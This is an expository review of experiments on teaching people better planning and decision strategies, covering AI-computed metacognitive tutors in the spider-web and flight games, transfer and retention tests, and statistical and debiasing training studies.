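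The best strategy is to open the nearest locations until the good branch is clear, then open exactly one of that branch's final locations. The player goes there if it shows +50 and to the other final location if it shows −50. This click deducts 30 points but replaces an even chance of winning or losing 50 with a certain gain of 50. Opening the second final location would waste points, because the first already reveals where the +50 is. This was the only strategy that reliably earned a positive score.

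Participants had 120 trials. They knew the highest and lowest possible rewards and the score that the best strategy could reach, but not what a click would cost. The share of participants using the best strategy rose from 0.79% on the first trial to 28.57% on the last. These are 3 and 108 of the 378 people who finished. He and Lieder analysed 349 of them, after excluding those who never clicked, and 108 of 349 would be 31%. Either way, more than two-thirds had not found the strategy after about 25 minutes of practice with immediate results.

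An aid that described this strategy could therefore improve a lot on practice alone. It could improve much less on practice in the web with the large rewards at the end, where many people find a good strategy within 35 trials. Whether an aid works better than practice alone may depend as much on how hard the strategy is to discover as on how the aid presents it.

Some people discovered the strategy quite suddenly. Thirty-six opened every location early on, at a heavy loss, and their early scores were among the worst in the experiment. They learned how the web worked and then switched to the best strategy. An aid that steered such people to that strategy from the start would prevent the loss, but it would also prevent the exploration that showed them why the strategy works.

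### What the learning models explain

He and Lieder fitted several models of learning to each person's clicks. Models that included learning described about 90% of people better than one that didn't. Among the learning models, metacognitive reinforcement learning, which adjusts the value of each kind of click according to results, fitted best for 61%. A model of mental habit, in which people repeat the clicks they have made most often, fitted best for 39%. Strategy selection learning, which chooses among strategies a person already has, fitted best for fewer than 1%, but it was at a disadvantage because its list of strategies included only a close approximation of the one people had to discover.

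The habit result is also misleading. Of the 36 sudden learners, 21 fell into the habit group because they kept repeating the best strategy once they had found it. The model fit the long flat stretch after the discovery but did not capture the discovery itself. In He and Lieder's simulations, all the fitted models found the strategy more slowly than people did.

In a 2025 study of individual differences, He and Lieder tried to close this gap by adding three mechanisms to the reinforcement model. The first is an internal reward for clicks that improve a person's plan. Models with this mechanism fitted about 30% of people best, and those people scored −2.99 points per trial on average, compared with −4.69 for the rest. The second allows for differences in how unpleasant people find effort. The 35% of people it fitted best had a similar advantage in score. In the third, people estimate after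 every click what they would earn by stopping at that point. The 9% it fitted best made 0.43 clicks per trial, compared with 1.70 for the others, and scored worse (−7.79 against −2.48).

None of these additions made the models learn as fast as people. He and Lieder also sorted people by their clicks, and the same clicks produced the scores, so the comparisons don't show that a mechanism caused better or worse scores. A group's average can still hide large differences in how its members learn, and an aid could easily help those who stop too early but do little for those who already explore.

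### When a learned strategy stops paying

All these players faced only one kind of web. Older experiments tested what happens when the rules change. In these experiments, people choose between the shares of two invented companies and pay to see clues about each one. One strategy, known as take-the-best, uses only the most reliable clue that differs between the two companies. Another weighs all the clues together.

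People often begin by wanting too much information. In an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks that Rieskamp reanalysed, 24 people made 180 choices each. Each of six clues cost 1 penny and a correct choice earned 7, so buying all six left at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 on average. Even so, Rieskamp estimated that people began with a slight preference for weighing the evidence. By the end, 11 of the 24 were most likely using take-the-best, and nine were still weighing the evidence.

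*Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews a series of such studies. Across 11 conditions in which the task was new, the share of people using take-the-best closely followed its payoff relative to that of weighing all the clues (a correlation of .83). But in a 2006 study by Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer, the payoffs changed after people had got used to them, and most people kept their old strategy. Neither a hint about the change nor a move to a similar task made much difference. People who had learned to weigh all the clues were somewhat more likely to keep their old strategy than people who had learned take-the-best.

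Rieskamp explains this slow adjustment with strategy selection learning, a theory in which people are slow to stop preferring a strategy that has often succeeded. An aid that guides someone through sixty successful choices could create the same kind of routine, which would look like lasting learning until the situation changed.

Habits of gathering information can also carry over. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, people who had just left a poor environment spread their search over too many options in the next one, and people who had left a rich environment concentrated on too few.

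### Transfer or fresh learning

He and colleagues' experiments show that people can learn a strategy that suits a particular environment. They don't show transfer, because nobody took a strategy from one environment to another, or retention, because practice and measurement took place in a single session. In Bröder and Schiffer's study, people did carry a strategy over to a new environment, but it no longer worked there.

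Of these studies, an experiment by Lieder that Jain and colleagues reanalysed came closest to showing useful transfer. People practised on three-step webs, some with feedback on their planning and some without, then played 20 trials on larger, five-step webs. Jain and colleagues conclude that both groups transferred backward planning to the larger webs. There, people used the best strategy on 21% of trials and did no planning on 16%. Larger problems may stop some people from planning at all. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* describes a small group who seemed to plan ahead in small decision trees but not in larger ones.

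Jain and colleagues don't describe a group that started on the five-step webs without earlier practice, so some of the people who planned backward there may have learned to do so during those 20 trials. Testing this would require comparing practised people with newcomers on their very first five-step trials, before either group had seen the reward for any route.

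## Tutors that give feedback on how a decision is made

In the spider game, a player who moves without opening any location still gains $24 or $48 half the time. If she learns from that reward, she learns not to open locations before moving. The result of a single trial is a poor measure of how well she planned, and a cognitive tutor can avoid this problem by giving feedback on the planning itself.

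Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built such a tutor for the web in which the large amounts come last. They compared its metacognitive feedback, about how a person reached a decision, with action feedback, about what they chose.

### Planning as a decision problem

To judge a click, the researchers needed to know what the best click would have been. They worked this out by treating planning itself as a decision problem, which they call a metalevel Markov decision process. In this problem, the player chooses what to find out next and when to stop looking, rather than where to move.

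The states of this problem are her beliefs, such as "the top left corner holds $24 and everything else is hidden". The actions are the mental operations open to her, which here means opening a hidden location or ending the planning and moving. A transition rule gives the probability of each new belief after a click. A reward rule charges $1 for each click and, when she stops, pays the expected total of the best route she knows. A planning strategy is then a rule that assigns an operation to every possible belief. The value of an operation c, given a belief b, is

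Q(b, c) = expected value of [ r(b, c, b′) + max Q(b′, c′) ]

where r is the fee or payment, b′ is the belief that results, and the maximum runs over the operations c′ available next. Q is what the operation brings at once plus what a perfect planner would earn from there on.

Suppose a player has opened every location except one. Her best known route earns $20. On the route through the unopened location, the first two steps total $6, and the last step is equally likely to add $24, add $48, subtract $24 or subtract $48. Opening the location costs $1. A quarter of the time she finds that the route earns $54, a quarter of the time she finds that it earns $30, and otherwise she takes the $20 route. The average is $31, or $30 after the fee, so opening the location has a value of 30 and moving now has a value of 20.

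That sum is complete because nothing is left to open afterwards. A program can work back from these late beliefs to the start of the trial, using the values for beliefs with one hidden location to calculate the values for beliefs with two, and so on. Each of the 12 locations is either hidden or shows one of four amounts, so there are about 244 million possible beliefs (5 to the power of 12), many of them mirror images of one another. A computer can handle this many, but each extra location multiplies the number by five.

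The calculation yields the backward planning described earlier, in which the player opens final locations until one shows $48. If none does, she goes to the best one. If several tie for best, she works backwards along their routes until one route is ahead.

### Why it pays to look at the end first

A simpler case shows why the best strategy starts there. A player must choose between two routes, each worth nothing on average, and may open one location on one of them before she moves. If she finds a gain, she takes that route, and if she finds a loss, she takes the other, which is still worth nothing on average.

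expected gain from one look = chance that it shows a gain × average size of the gain

A location at the first step hides a gain half the time, and the gain is $2 or $4, or $3 on average, so looking there is worth 0.5 × $3 = $1.50. A look is worth 0.5 × $6 = $3 at the second step and 0.5 × $36 = $18 at the last. After the $1 fee, the three looks are worth $0.50, $2 and $17. Someone who begins near the spider still gains on average, but she would gain much more by looking at the last step first.

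This one-step calculation simplifies the full one. It covers two routes instead of six and assumes that she moves straight after the look, whereas Q takes all her later clicks into account. The difference matters in a web where every location hides a gain or loss of $5 or $10. There, the one-step calculation gives a gain of $3.75 wherever she looks. But a first-step location lies on two routes and a final location on only one, so what she learns from the first-step location can guide more of her later clicks. Callaway and colleagues found that the best strategy for that web favours locations that lie on several routes.

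### From a mistake to a waiting time

The tutor compares every click, and the decision to stop clicking, with the best operation available at that moment:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

The player in the example who moves when she should have opened the last location has a loss of 30 − 20 = 10. An optimal operation has a loss of zero and brings no delay. After any other operation she has to wait:

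waiting time in seconds = 2 + a × loss

Callaway and colleagues set the constant *a* so that someone who moved without planning waited 42 seconds. The best strategy earns about $40 a trial and moving without planning earns nothing on average, so *a* must be close to one second per dollar. The player in the example would wait about 12 seconds.

She also sees a message. If she should have opened a different location, the tutor highlights the best ones and displays "You should have inspected one of the highlighted nodes." If she should have stopped, the message says that she shouldn't have inspected any more. Everyone, with or without the tutor, had to spend at least seven seconds on each trial, so that nobody could save time by skipping the planning.

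The formula penalises stopping too early far more than clicking in the wrong place. A misplaced click can never lose the player more than its $1 fee, because she can ignore what it showed and carry on as before. She therefore waits only two to three seconds after a misplaced click, but can wait 42 seconds after stopping too early. The delays mostly teach her to look before she moves, and the highlighted locations show her where to look.

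The method is based on reward shaping, a technique from robotics in which engineers add extra rewards to a task so that a machine learns it faster. According to the theory of metacognitive reinforcement learning, people learn to plan partly by reinforcement. If so, an immediate penalty in proportion to the mistake should speed up their learning too. The penalty can only respond to clicks, so a player gets no feedback on any planning she does in her head.

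### Unaided play on the trained task

To compare results across webs, Callaway and colleagues convert a player's score s into a relative score:

relative score = 100 × (s − score from random moves) ÷ (score of the best strategy − score from random moves)

The relative score is 0 for choosing routes at random and 100 for the best strategy. In the web with the large amounts at the end, a player who makes $30 a trial after fees scores about 75.

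Experiment 1 used that web. The researchers randomly assigned 151 people to metacognitive feedback, action feedback or no feedback for 10 training trials, then had everyone play 20 trials without a tutor. Experiment 4 repeated this design with 179 people and the web with the same amounts at every step, where there is no obvious rule for where to look. The table gives the average relative scores on the unaided trials.

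| Feedback in training | Experiment 1: large amounts last | Experiment 4: same amounts at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | 94.4 | 77.2 |
| Action | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| None | 77.0 | 59.0 |

In experiment 1, the 17-point gap between the tutor and practice alone was worth about $7 a trial. People who had trained with the tutor looked at a final location first on 97.7% of the test trials, against 66.1% for people who had practised without feedback. In a statistical analysis, this strategy accounted for the tutor's whole benefit. Scores fell into two clusters, which suggests that most people either had the strategy or did not, and that the tutor mainly raised the number who had it.

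Action feedback did not clearly beat practice alone in either experiment. One reason may be that the feedback on a player's first move depended on amounts she had not seen. Suppose she opens one final location, finds $48 and goes there, as the best strategy requires. If another branch also hides $48, with better amounts on the way, she has to wait as a penalty and reads that she should have moved in the other direction. The message also doesn't help her decide where to look next time.

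In experiment 4 the tutor taught less of the strategy but still improved the score. The researchers identified one sophisticated approach, similar to the best one, in which the player searches for a branch that begins with a gain and then skips ahead to its final locations. People used it 16.8% of the time after metacognitive feedback and 0.6% of the time after no feedback. Tutored players were therefore doing something else most of the time, and their planning had improved in ways that are harder to describe.

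Players in these experiments did better than people with no feedback as soon as the tutor was removed, even though it had responded to every planning step of every training trial. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback this frequent should make people dependent on it. No group received metacognitive feedback on only some of its trials, so less frequent feedback might have worked even better.

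### The penalty and the message

The tutor combines an unpleasant wait with information about what would have been better. To separate the two in Experiment 6, Callaway and colleagues assigned 417 people to one of four kinds of training in the web with the large amounts last, then tested them on 15 unaided trials. People in the groups without penalties waited longer between training trials, so that everyone spent roughly the same time on the task.

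| | No waiting penalty | Waiting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No message about the best click | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Message about the best click | 71.8 | 87.5 |

Only the full combination of penalty and message did significantly better than no feedback (p = .024). Neither part made a detectable difference on its own. The researchers conclude that both parts are needed, but elsewhere in the paper they add that the penalty is especially important.

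The averages give some support to the idea that the penalty caused most of the improvement. The two groups with penalties averaged 8.8 points more than the two without, while the two groups with messages averaged only 2.9 points more than the two without. But the penalty alone beat the message alone by 5.9 points, with wide and overlapping margins of error (69.6 to 85.4 for the penalty, 62.9 to 80.2 for the message), and Callaway and colleagues report no direct test of that difference. If the penalty caused most of the improvement, it should also have helped by itself, but it raised the score by only 1.9 points.

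A more natural reading is that the delay and the message each make up for a weakness in the other. Someone who waits twelve seconds without a message knows that she has made a large mistake, but not what she should have done. Someone who sees a message for only a second can click on without taking it in.

The message stayed on the screen for the whole delay, which was one second without a penalty and longer with one. People who received both the message and the penalty therefore had more time to study the better click, and had nothing else to do meanwhile. Their advantage could come from the extra study time, the unpleasantness of waiting, or both. The study could have distinguished these explanations by adding a group that saw the message for equally long without any suggestion that the delay was a punishment.

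### Demonstrations for larger problems

The penalty may not be essential. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, built tutors that never penalise learners and instead demonstrate the best strategy click by click while they watch. They cite an earlier draft of the Callaway research in which videos of this kind taught people as well as feedback on their own clicks did.

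The main aim was to handle larger problems, since exact calculation soon becomes impossible as problems grow. The method splits planning into choosing a destination and planning the way there. It let a computer find strategies for networks of up to 540 locations within eight hours, compared with 36 locations for the earlier method it extended.

They tested it on a game in which people route an aeroplane across airports to one of 10 final destinations, four to six steps away. The 168 participants each had 10 training trials, followed by 15 unaided test trials. People who had watched demonstrations of the new strategy earned 204 points a trial, compared with 177 for people who had practised alone. People who had trained with the older feedback tutor earned 167, which was not significantly different from practice alone.

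The comparison with the feedback tutor doesn't cleanly test feedback against demonstration, because the feedback group trained on a small three-step problem, the largest for which the researchers could calculate exact feedback. The people who practised alone used the aeroplane game itself. Demonstrations of a strategy computed for a reduced game with two destinations also did no better than practice alone. The benefit seems to have come from teaching a strategy computed for the full task.

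In a second experiment, every route to a destination passed through a location with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss, and people lost 10 points for each location they inspected. The best strategy is to choose a destination, check the dangerous location on the way, and switch to another destination if the loss is there. People who had watched the demonstrations averaged −27 points a trial over five unaided trials, compared with −103 for those who had practised alone and −108 for those who had used the feedback tutor on a smaller version of the task. Choosing a route blindly would earn about −100 on average, since the expected loss is 150 points and the destination is worth 50. This suggests that people learned a good deal from the demonstrations but nothing useful from practice alone. The computed strategy earned about 51, and Consul and colleagues accept that people did not fully understand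 it from watching.

These scores leave out 30 people who opened no location on more than half of the test trials. The researchers excluded them as inattentive, but failing to look is also the mistake that training was supposed to correct. Such people would have scored close to −100, so excluding them barely changed the averages of people who had practised alone or used the feedback tutor, but it may have raised the average of those who had watched the demonstrations. Even if all 30 had been in the demonstration group, its average would have been about −56, still well above the other two.

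### Planning with unreliable information

In all these games a click reveals the true amount, but real planning is less certain. Someone deciding which bus to take can only guess when it will arrive, and may want to check again. *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (Heindrich, Consul and Lieder, 2024) adds this uncertainty to the aeroplane game. Each look at an airport gives a noisy estimate of its value, and the player can look again to improve the estimate.

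The values of final airports in this game vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20. At a typical setting, a single look is somewhat more precise than the starting guess of zero. If the first look shows +30, the estimate rises from 0 to 20, and if the second also shows +30, it rises to 24. Each further look helps less, and the player has to judge when another is no longer worth the cost.

A player can look at the same airport any number of times, so the exact calculation is out of reach. The researchers returned to a one-step calculation, much like the one that explains backward planning:

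value of a look = chance that it changes the best route × average improvement when it does − cost of the look

A computer can work this out in a few hundredths of a second, quickly enough to give feedback during a game. Because the values are only approximate, the tutor no longer scales the penalty to the size of each mistake. Any look that is clearly worse than the best one brings a wait of three seconds. Stopping too early brings three seconds plus up to four more, depending on how valuable another look would be:

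waiting time = 3 + 4 × (value of the best look now ÷ highest value of any earlier look)

If the best look is now worth a quarter of what the best one was worth earlier, the player waits four seconds.

The tutor also started with small networks, because a beginner who can click anywhere in a network of 60 airports will make many mistakes, and wait after each one, before finding a good look by chance. It began with 8 airports and a choice between two looks, then moved to 16 airports and three looks, 30 airports and four looks, and finally the whole network. At each size, people watched one demonstration and practised twice with feedback.

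The researchers recruited 330 people and kept 293 for the analysis, following rules set in advance. One control group practised alone on networks of the same sizes. Another used a sham tutor, which resembled the real one but offered random choices, gave meaningless feedback and demonstrated random looks. All three groups then played 10 unaided trials on the full network.

| | Tutor | Sham tutor | Practice alone |
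|---|---|---|---|
| Median score per trial | 22.67 | 14.11 | 11.46 |
| Began by looking at a final airport | 84% | 55% | 23% |
| Worked back from the end on most trials | 71.4% | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| Median share of looks that matched the computed strategy | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The sham tutor is a demanding control because it showed people the network's layout and had them look at airports all over it. Its users were much more likely to plan backwards than people who practised alone. Their scores were not significantly higher, though, so the real tutor's advantage can't have come only from seeing distant airports.

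On the same problems, the computed strategy had a median score of 22.41. The tutored players did as well as the strategy they had learned from, although only about a third of their looks matched it. Several ways of planning evidently work about equally well here, so a high unaided score doesn't show that someone has internalised the particular strategy a tutor taught. Matching the strategy's score doesn't mean that people played perfectly either, because the version used in training scored 5.6 points less on average than one the researchers developed later.

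People learned where to begin more easily than how often to look again. Even after the tutor, the median player never matched the computed strategy on whether to repeat a look. Their most common mistake was looking too many times when choosing a destination, which they did on 69% of test trials. This lowered their scores only slightly, because each look took off about 0.05 points. Players without a tutor mostly started with the nearest airports, which lowered their scores far more.

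### Choosing among projects

The last of these tutors, from *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024), teaches a decision closer to working life. The learner chooses one of five investment projects and can pay experts to rate them. Heindrich and Lieder modelled the task on a real choice at an Iranian financial institution, where six experts rated five projects on six criteria. They assumed that each rating costs $5,000 in a decision worth $10 million, and allowed at most five ratings.

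Nearly half of the total weight falls on one criterion, the organisation's readiness for the project, and two of the six experts are more reliable than the others. In the computed strategy, the decision-maker asks one of these two to rate a project's readiness. If the rating is 5, the top mark, she asks the other for a second opinion, and if that is also a 5 she chooses the project. If either rating is lower, she moves on to another project, until she has used up her five ratings.

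The tutor offered a choice of possible requests, marked the best one after each mistake and imposed a short wait. It began with two projects and one possible request, and built up to five projects and nine requests. Heindrich and Lieder compared it with practice alone and with a sham tutor that gave random feedback. The 301 participants each had 10 training problems and 10 unaided test problems.

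Zero on their scale is the score of a program that makes five random requests and then chooses the project that looks best. People who had practised alone scored −0.02 and people who had used the sham tutor scored 0.02, so after ten rounds of practice neither group did better than that program. The tutored group scored 0.33, a modest but statistically clear gain (0.35 standard deviations over practice alone). That is a little over a quarter of the computed strategy's score of 1.17.

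The learners picked up some parts of the strategy but not others. After tutoring, 73% of first requests went to a reliable expert and 64% concerned the most important criterion, compared with 43% for each after practice alone. Both groups were equally good at moving on after a disappointing rating (65%), so this apparently needs no teaching. Few people learned to seek a second opinion after a top mark. Tutored people did so on 11% of test trials and untutored people on 7%, though these rates may be low partly because a top mark has to come up first.

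The full strategy can be stated in a few sentences, but the tutor only marked the best request each time and left people to work out the rule. They might have learned more if someone had told them the rule. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2019) found that practising with an earlier version of the spider-game tutor can have benefits beyond being told the strategy in words, but the main lesson in that task was to look at the end first. The project-selection experiment had no group that received a written description, so it can't show whether feedback is the better way to teach a strategy with several conditions.

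## Whether tutored strategies carry over and last

Most of the tutoring experiments so far tested people minutes after training, on the kind of problem they had just practised. But people make real decisions later, and those decisions seldom look like the exercises. Callaway and colleagues therefore tested people under conditions progressively further from the training. They kept their ten training trials in the spider's web with the large amounts last, and changed what came afterwards.

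### A larger problem, at once and a day later

The test in experiment 2 was a game in which players routed an aeroplane across a network of airports, planning five steps ahead instead of three and paying $3 instead of $1 to look at an airport. The amounts at the airports varied continuously around zero and were more than three times as spread out at the final airports as at any earlier step. The researchers chose these amounts so that looking at the end first remained a good strategy. They recruited 297 people and left out 25 who thought they might have taken part before.

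Experiment 3 repeated the design with another 297 people, 18 of whom the researchers excluded. Participants had to wait at least 24 hours after beginning the training before they could start the flight game.

The table shows the average relative scores, along with those from a later road-trip experiment. Zero is still the score for choosing routes at random. But the researchers had no exact best strategy to compare people with in these tasks, so 100 is the score of a simple program that checks final destinations until it finds one that is good enough.

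| Training | Flights, straight after | Flights, a day later | Road trip, straight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive feedback | 74.6 | 81.2 | 52.2 |
| Action feedback | 57.0 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| No feedback | 57.5 | 57.6 | 43.9 |
| Planning video, no game | – | – | 42.4 |

Straight after training, tutored people scored 17 points more on the flight problem than people who had practised alone, the same lead as on the web they had trained on in experiment 1. Everyone found the flights harder, but the tutor's advantage was no smaller on this larger problem. In both flight experiments, a statistical analysis attributed the whole advantage to backward planning.

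A day later, the tutored group's lead was 24 points. The two experiments involved different people, and the margins of error for the tutored groups overlap (67.2 to 81.4 straight after, 74.9 to 86.7 a day later), so this doesn't show that the effect of tutoring grew overnight. But a lead after a day does count against the guidance hypothesis, which predicts that constant feedback makes people dependent on it.

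The 248 people (83.5%) who returned for the second day first read a reminder of how the game worked. Dropout was almost the same in all three groups (15.8% after metacognitive feedback, 16.2% after action feedback and 17.5% after none), which suggests that the tutor did not distort the result by causing struggling people to quit.

The scores are averages over 20 test trials, and players saw the reward for each route as they went, so the scores include anything people relearned on the second day. A score from the first flight alone would be a purer measure of memory. One day is also a short delay for a test of retention. The finding still seems fairly solid, because Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering and Teaching Optimal Planning Strategies*, had already reported that the strategies transferred to larger problems and that this transfer lasted 24 hours.

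### From the web to a road trip

Experiment 5 tested far transfer with a version of the road trip that Becker and colleagues also used. Participants played a travel agent looking for a cheap route to any city with an airport. They typed a city's name into a search engine to see its lowest hotel price, and an internet café charged them $0.25 a second. Each search took four seconds and so cost at least $1. In cities with an airport, one hotel always cost $100 and the others cost $320 to $380. Hotels elsewhere cost $130 to $145. Nobody told the participants about these prices beforehand.

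The road trip and the web have the same basic structure, with the big differences at the end, but the two tasks otherwise have little in common. In the road trip, people typed city names instead of clicking on a web, worked against the clock, and tried to keep costs down instead of collecting gains. Several routes could also lead to the same destination.

Three groups trained in the spider game with metacognitive feedback (233 people), action feedback (235) or no feedback (242). A fourth group of 253 watched a video about if–then plans, in which people decide in advance what they will do in a particular situation. All four groups then planned eight road trips. The researchers recruited 1,380 people and excluded 112 who might have taken part before. The four groups total only 963, and the main text does not account for the other 305.

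The tutored group scored highest, but only 8 points (0.18 standard deviations) above the people who had practised alone. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen tutored person would beat a randomly chosen person from the practice group about 55 times in 100, compared with about 62 on the flights straight after training.

Because they expected a small effect, the researchers preregistered one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The tutor's lead over practice alone had a p-value of .023, which would be about .046 on an ordinary two-tailed test, just under the usual .05 limit. Its 3-point lead over action feedback was not significant even on the more lenient test (p = .202). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the tutor beats practice alone on a very different task, but not that feedback on how people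 decide transfers further than feedback on what they choose, although that had been the clearest result in the web and flight tasks.

People's clicks and searches show how much of the strategy carried over from the game to the road trips. By the end of training, almost all the tutored people were planning backwards, compared with about half of the others who had played the game. The rate fell sharply on the first road trip. Over the eight trips, tutored people looked up an airport hotel first 46.3% of the time, compared with 39.4% for each of the other two groups that had played the game and 23.5% for people who had watched the video. The 7-point difference between the tutored group and the other players would not be significant on a two-tailed test (p of about .07).

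Practice without the tutor therefore accounts for 16 points of the 23-point difference in looking ahead between the video group and the tutored group. Yet people who practised alone scored only 1.5 points more than people who watched the video. This does not fit easily with the researchers' analysis, in which backward planning explains the tutor's whole effect on the scores. Perhaps the video helped people in some other way.

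Participants also had a lot of help connecting the two tasks. Between training and test, the researchers told them that the spider game was a metaphor for life, then asked them to put the lesson into words, think of a situation where it might apply, and describe how it could help them plan a road trip. The test that followed was a road trip. So the experiment measured whether people can apply a lesson when someone has just pointed them to the right problem, which falls short of internalising it. Callaway and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on real-world transfer, because people could guess that two tasks in one online experiment were related.

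### Knowing when a strategy fits

In all three experiments, the researchers chose test problems that suited the taught strategy. In Experiment 7, people who had trained with the tutor were instead tested in an environment where backward planning was neither especially effective nor particularly ineffective, and they kept using it.

The researchers conclude that tutored people learned a concrete planning strategy but did not gain insight into the structure of the problem. They also conclude that people find it hard to tell which situations suit the strategy, and they want this solved before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

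The table applies the previous section's one-step calculation to three webs from other experiments, to show how much depends on the situation. The calculation gives the expected gain from a single look, after the $1 fee, when a player chooses between two routes.

| Where the large amounts are | Look at the first step | Look at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | $0.50 | $17 |
| Nowhere, all steps alike | $2.75 | $2.75 |
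| First step | $17 | $0.50 |

Looking at the end first is excellent in the first web, harmless in the second and nearly useless in the third. A player who has learned only "look at the end first" will do it in all three. A player who has learned "look where the amounts differ most" will also look at the end first in the first web, but will use a different strategy in the third. Both would get the same score on a test that used only webs of the first kind, as the tests in experiments 2, 3 and 5 did. High transfer scores in those experiments show that people can apply a strategy in a new setting, but not that they know when to stop using it.

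This matters for the overall value of training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned strategy adds 8 points where it fits and takes away 12 where it does not, and that a person uses it everywhere. If a share *f* of her decisions suit it, her average change is

8 × f − 12 × (1 − f)

which is positive only when f is above 0.6. If half her decisions suit the strategy, she ends up 2 points worse off than before the training, even though every test on suitable problems would show a gain of 8.

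Experiment 7 doesn't settle how serious the problem is, because the old strategy still worked tolerably well. The players may have noticed the change and reasonably decided that looking for a better strategy wasn't worth the trouble. A harder test would put them in the third web, where the old strategy works badly. Bröder and Schiffer's experiment on choosing shares suggests that many would keep it even there, since most of its participants stuck with an old strategy after a change in payoffs had made it a poor choice.

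Research on tutoring in logic and probability supports the distinction between knowing how to use a strategy and knowing when to use it. In *How and When*, Abdelshiheed, Barnes and Chi trained students on a logic tutor whose default strategy was forward chaining (reasoning from the given facts towards the conclusion) and whose alternative was backward chaining (starting from the conclusion and asking what would establish it). The students then moved to a probability tutor that supported only backward chaining. *Mixing Backward- with Forward-Chaining for Metacognitive Skill Acquisition and Transfer* (Abdelshiheed, Hostetter and colleagues, 2023) reports that students who know both how and when to use a strategy outperform the rest across such subjects. These comparisons group students by what they know, so part of the difference may reflect that abler students know more.

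The spider-game tutor gives people no obvious way to learn when to use the strategy it teaches. Its messages name the location a player should have inspected but don't explain why, and every training web has the same pattern of amounts. Callaway and colleagues suggest highlighting the features of a problem that make the strategy work, and adding text that compares a player's click with a better one, for instance by noting that one inspects an immediate outcome and the other a final one. Training on a mixture of webs, including some where backward planning works badly, is another obvious thing to try.

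In experiment 8, they tested how complex the training task needs to be. It had to be complex enough to capture the essential structure of the environment where people will use the strategy, but further complexity brought diminishing returns. Consul and colleagues' results fit this, because only training in a strategy computed for the full aeroplane game beat practice alone. A simplified exercise can apparently be enough if it keeps the features that make the strategy work.

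### Rules of reasoning taught in an hour

By the 1980s, psychologists were testing whether trained reasoning transfers. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Brief laboratory sessions made people use statistical reasoning more often and more effectively.

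In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett gives an example of the problems involved. A school-leaver is choosing between two colleges. His friends at college A like it a lot, and his friends at college B are less satisfied. He visits each for a day. A professor at A brushes him off, and he meets lively people at B. Most people without statistical training say he should go where he enjoyed himself. But one day is a tiny sample of college life, and his friends have seen far more of it.

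The training worked whether teachers explained the rule abstractly, using coloured balls in an urn, or taught it through everyday examples. It worked best when they did both. In Nisbett's 1991 study with Geoffrey Fong, the effects lasted at least several weeks, and people who had learned from concrete examples could apply the rule to problems with quite different subject matter.

Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that most college students in that study still did not apply the training to the example problems. Both claims can be true. If 10% of untrained students and 30% of trained students used the rule, for example, training would have tripled its use, but 70% of trained students would still not have used it. Similarly, tutored people in the road trip looked ahead more often than others but still started somewhere else on more than half of their trips.

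Training in cost-benefit rules comes closer to decision-making. One such rule is to ignore sunk costs, which are money already spent that can't be recovered. Suppose someone has tickets for a basketball game tonight, but the star player is out and it has begun to snow. The ticket money is gone either way, so she should go only if the evening is still worth the drive. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett taught students this rule in less than an hour. Two weeks later they telephoned the students, pretending to conduct an opinion poll, and asked questions that looked nothing like the training problems. The trained students followed the rule more than untrained students did.

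Nobody gave the students a reason to think about their training, which strengthens this test, but they were answering questions about choices rather than making them, which weakens it. *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, the 1990 paper on the work, accordingly reports effects on people's reasoning and self-reported behaviour. Nisbett adds that professors who regularly use these rules earn more, and that students who use them get better grades than their test scores predict. These are correlations, and he asks whether cleverer people simply use the rules more. The comparison with test scores partly answers that for students, but it can't show that learning the rules caused the better grades.

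A lot of education has no such effect. Students who had taken a single economics course were no more likely to use cost-benefit rules than students who had taken none. A course in formal logic did not improve everyday reasoning with "if" statements. Two years of graduate study in psychology made people much better at spotting problems such as self-selection, while two years of chemistry or law made no difference. Nisbett attributes the pattern to what people already know. Training sharpens their rough idea that small samples mislead, but much of formal logic has no everyday counterpart to build on. People probably have a rough idea of backward planning too, because many players discover it without help.

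### Training against bias, tested in the field

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge et al., 2015) tested debiasing training, which tries to reduce systematic errors of judgement. In two experiments, people played a computer game or watched an instructional video once, then were tested immediately and again at least two months later. The experiments covered six biases, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% at the later test. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times.

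Such tests cover the same biases that the training named, which may remind people to be careful. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to avoid this reminder. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes one training session on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The students also had to solve a business case, which nobody connected with the training. In it they decided whether to enter a race, a choice modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The course timetable determined whether each student took the training before or after the case.

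Trained students were less likely to choose the reckless option of racing. The accepted manuscript and the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* report a 29% reduction, but the abstract of the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), reports 19%. The effect was as strong in students who had trained 43 days or more before the case as in those who had trained 11 days before. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments in favour of racing, which suggests that the training had changed how they weighed the evidence. They were less confident in their choice than untrained students. Their doubt may have been healthy, but because caution was correct in the single case tested, it is unclear whether the training improved their judgement or would also have made them hesitate over a race that was safe to enter.

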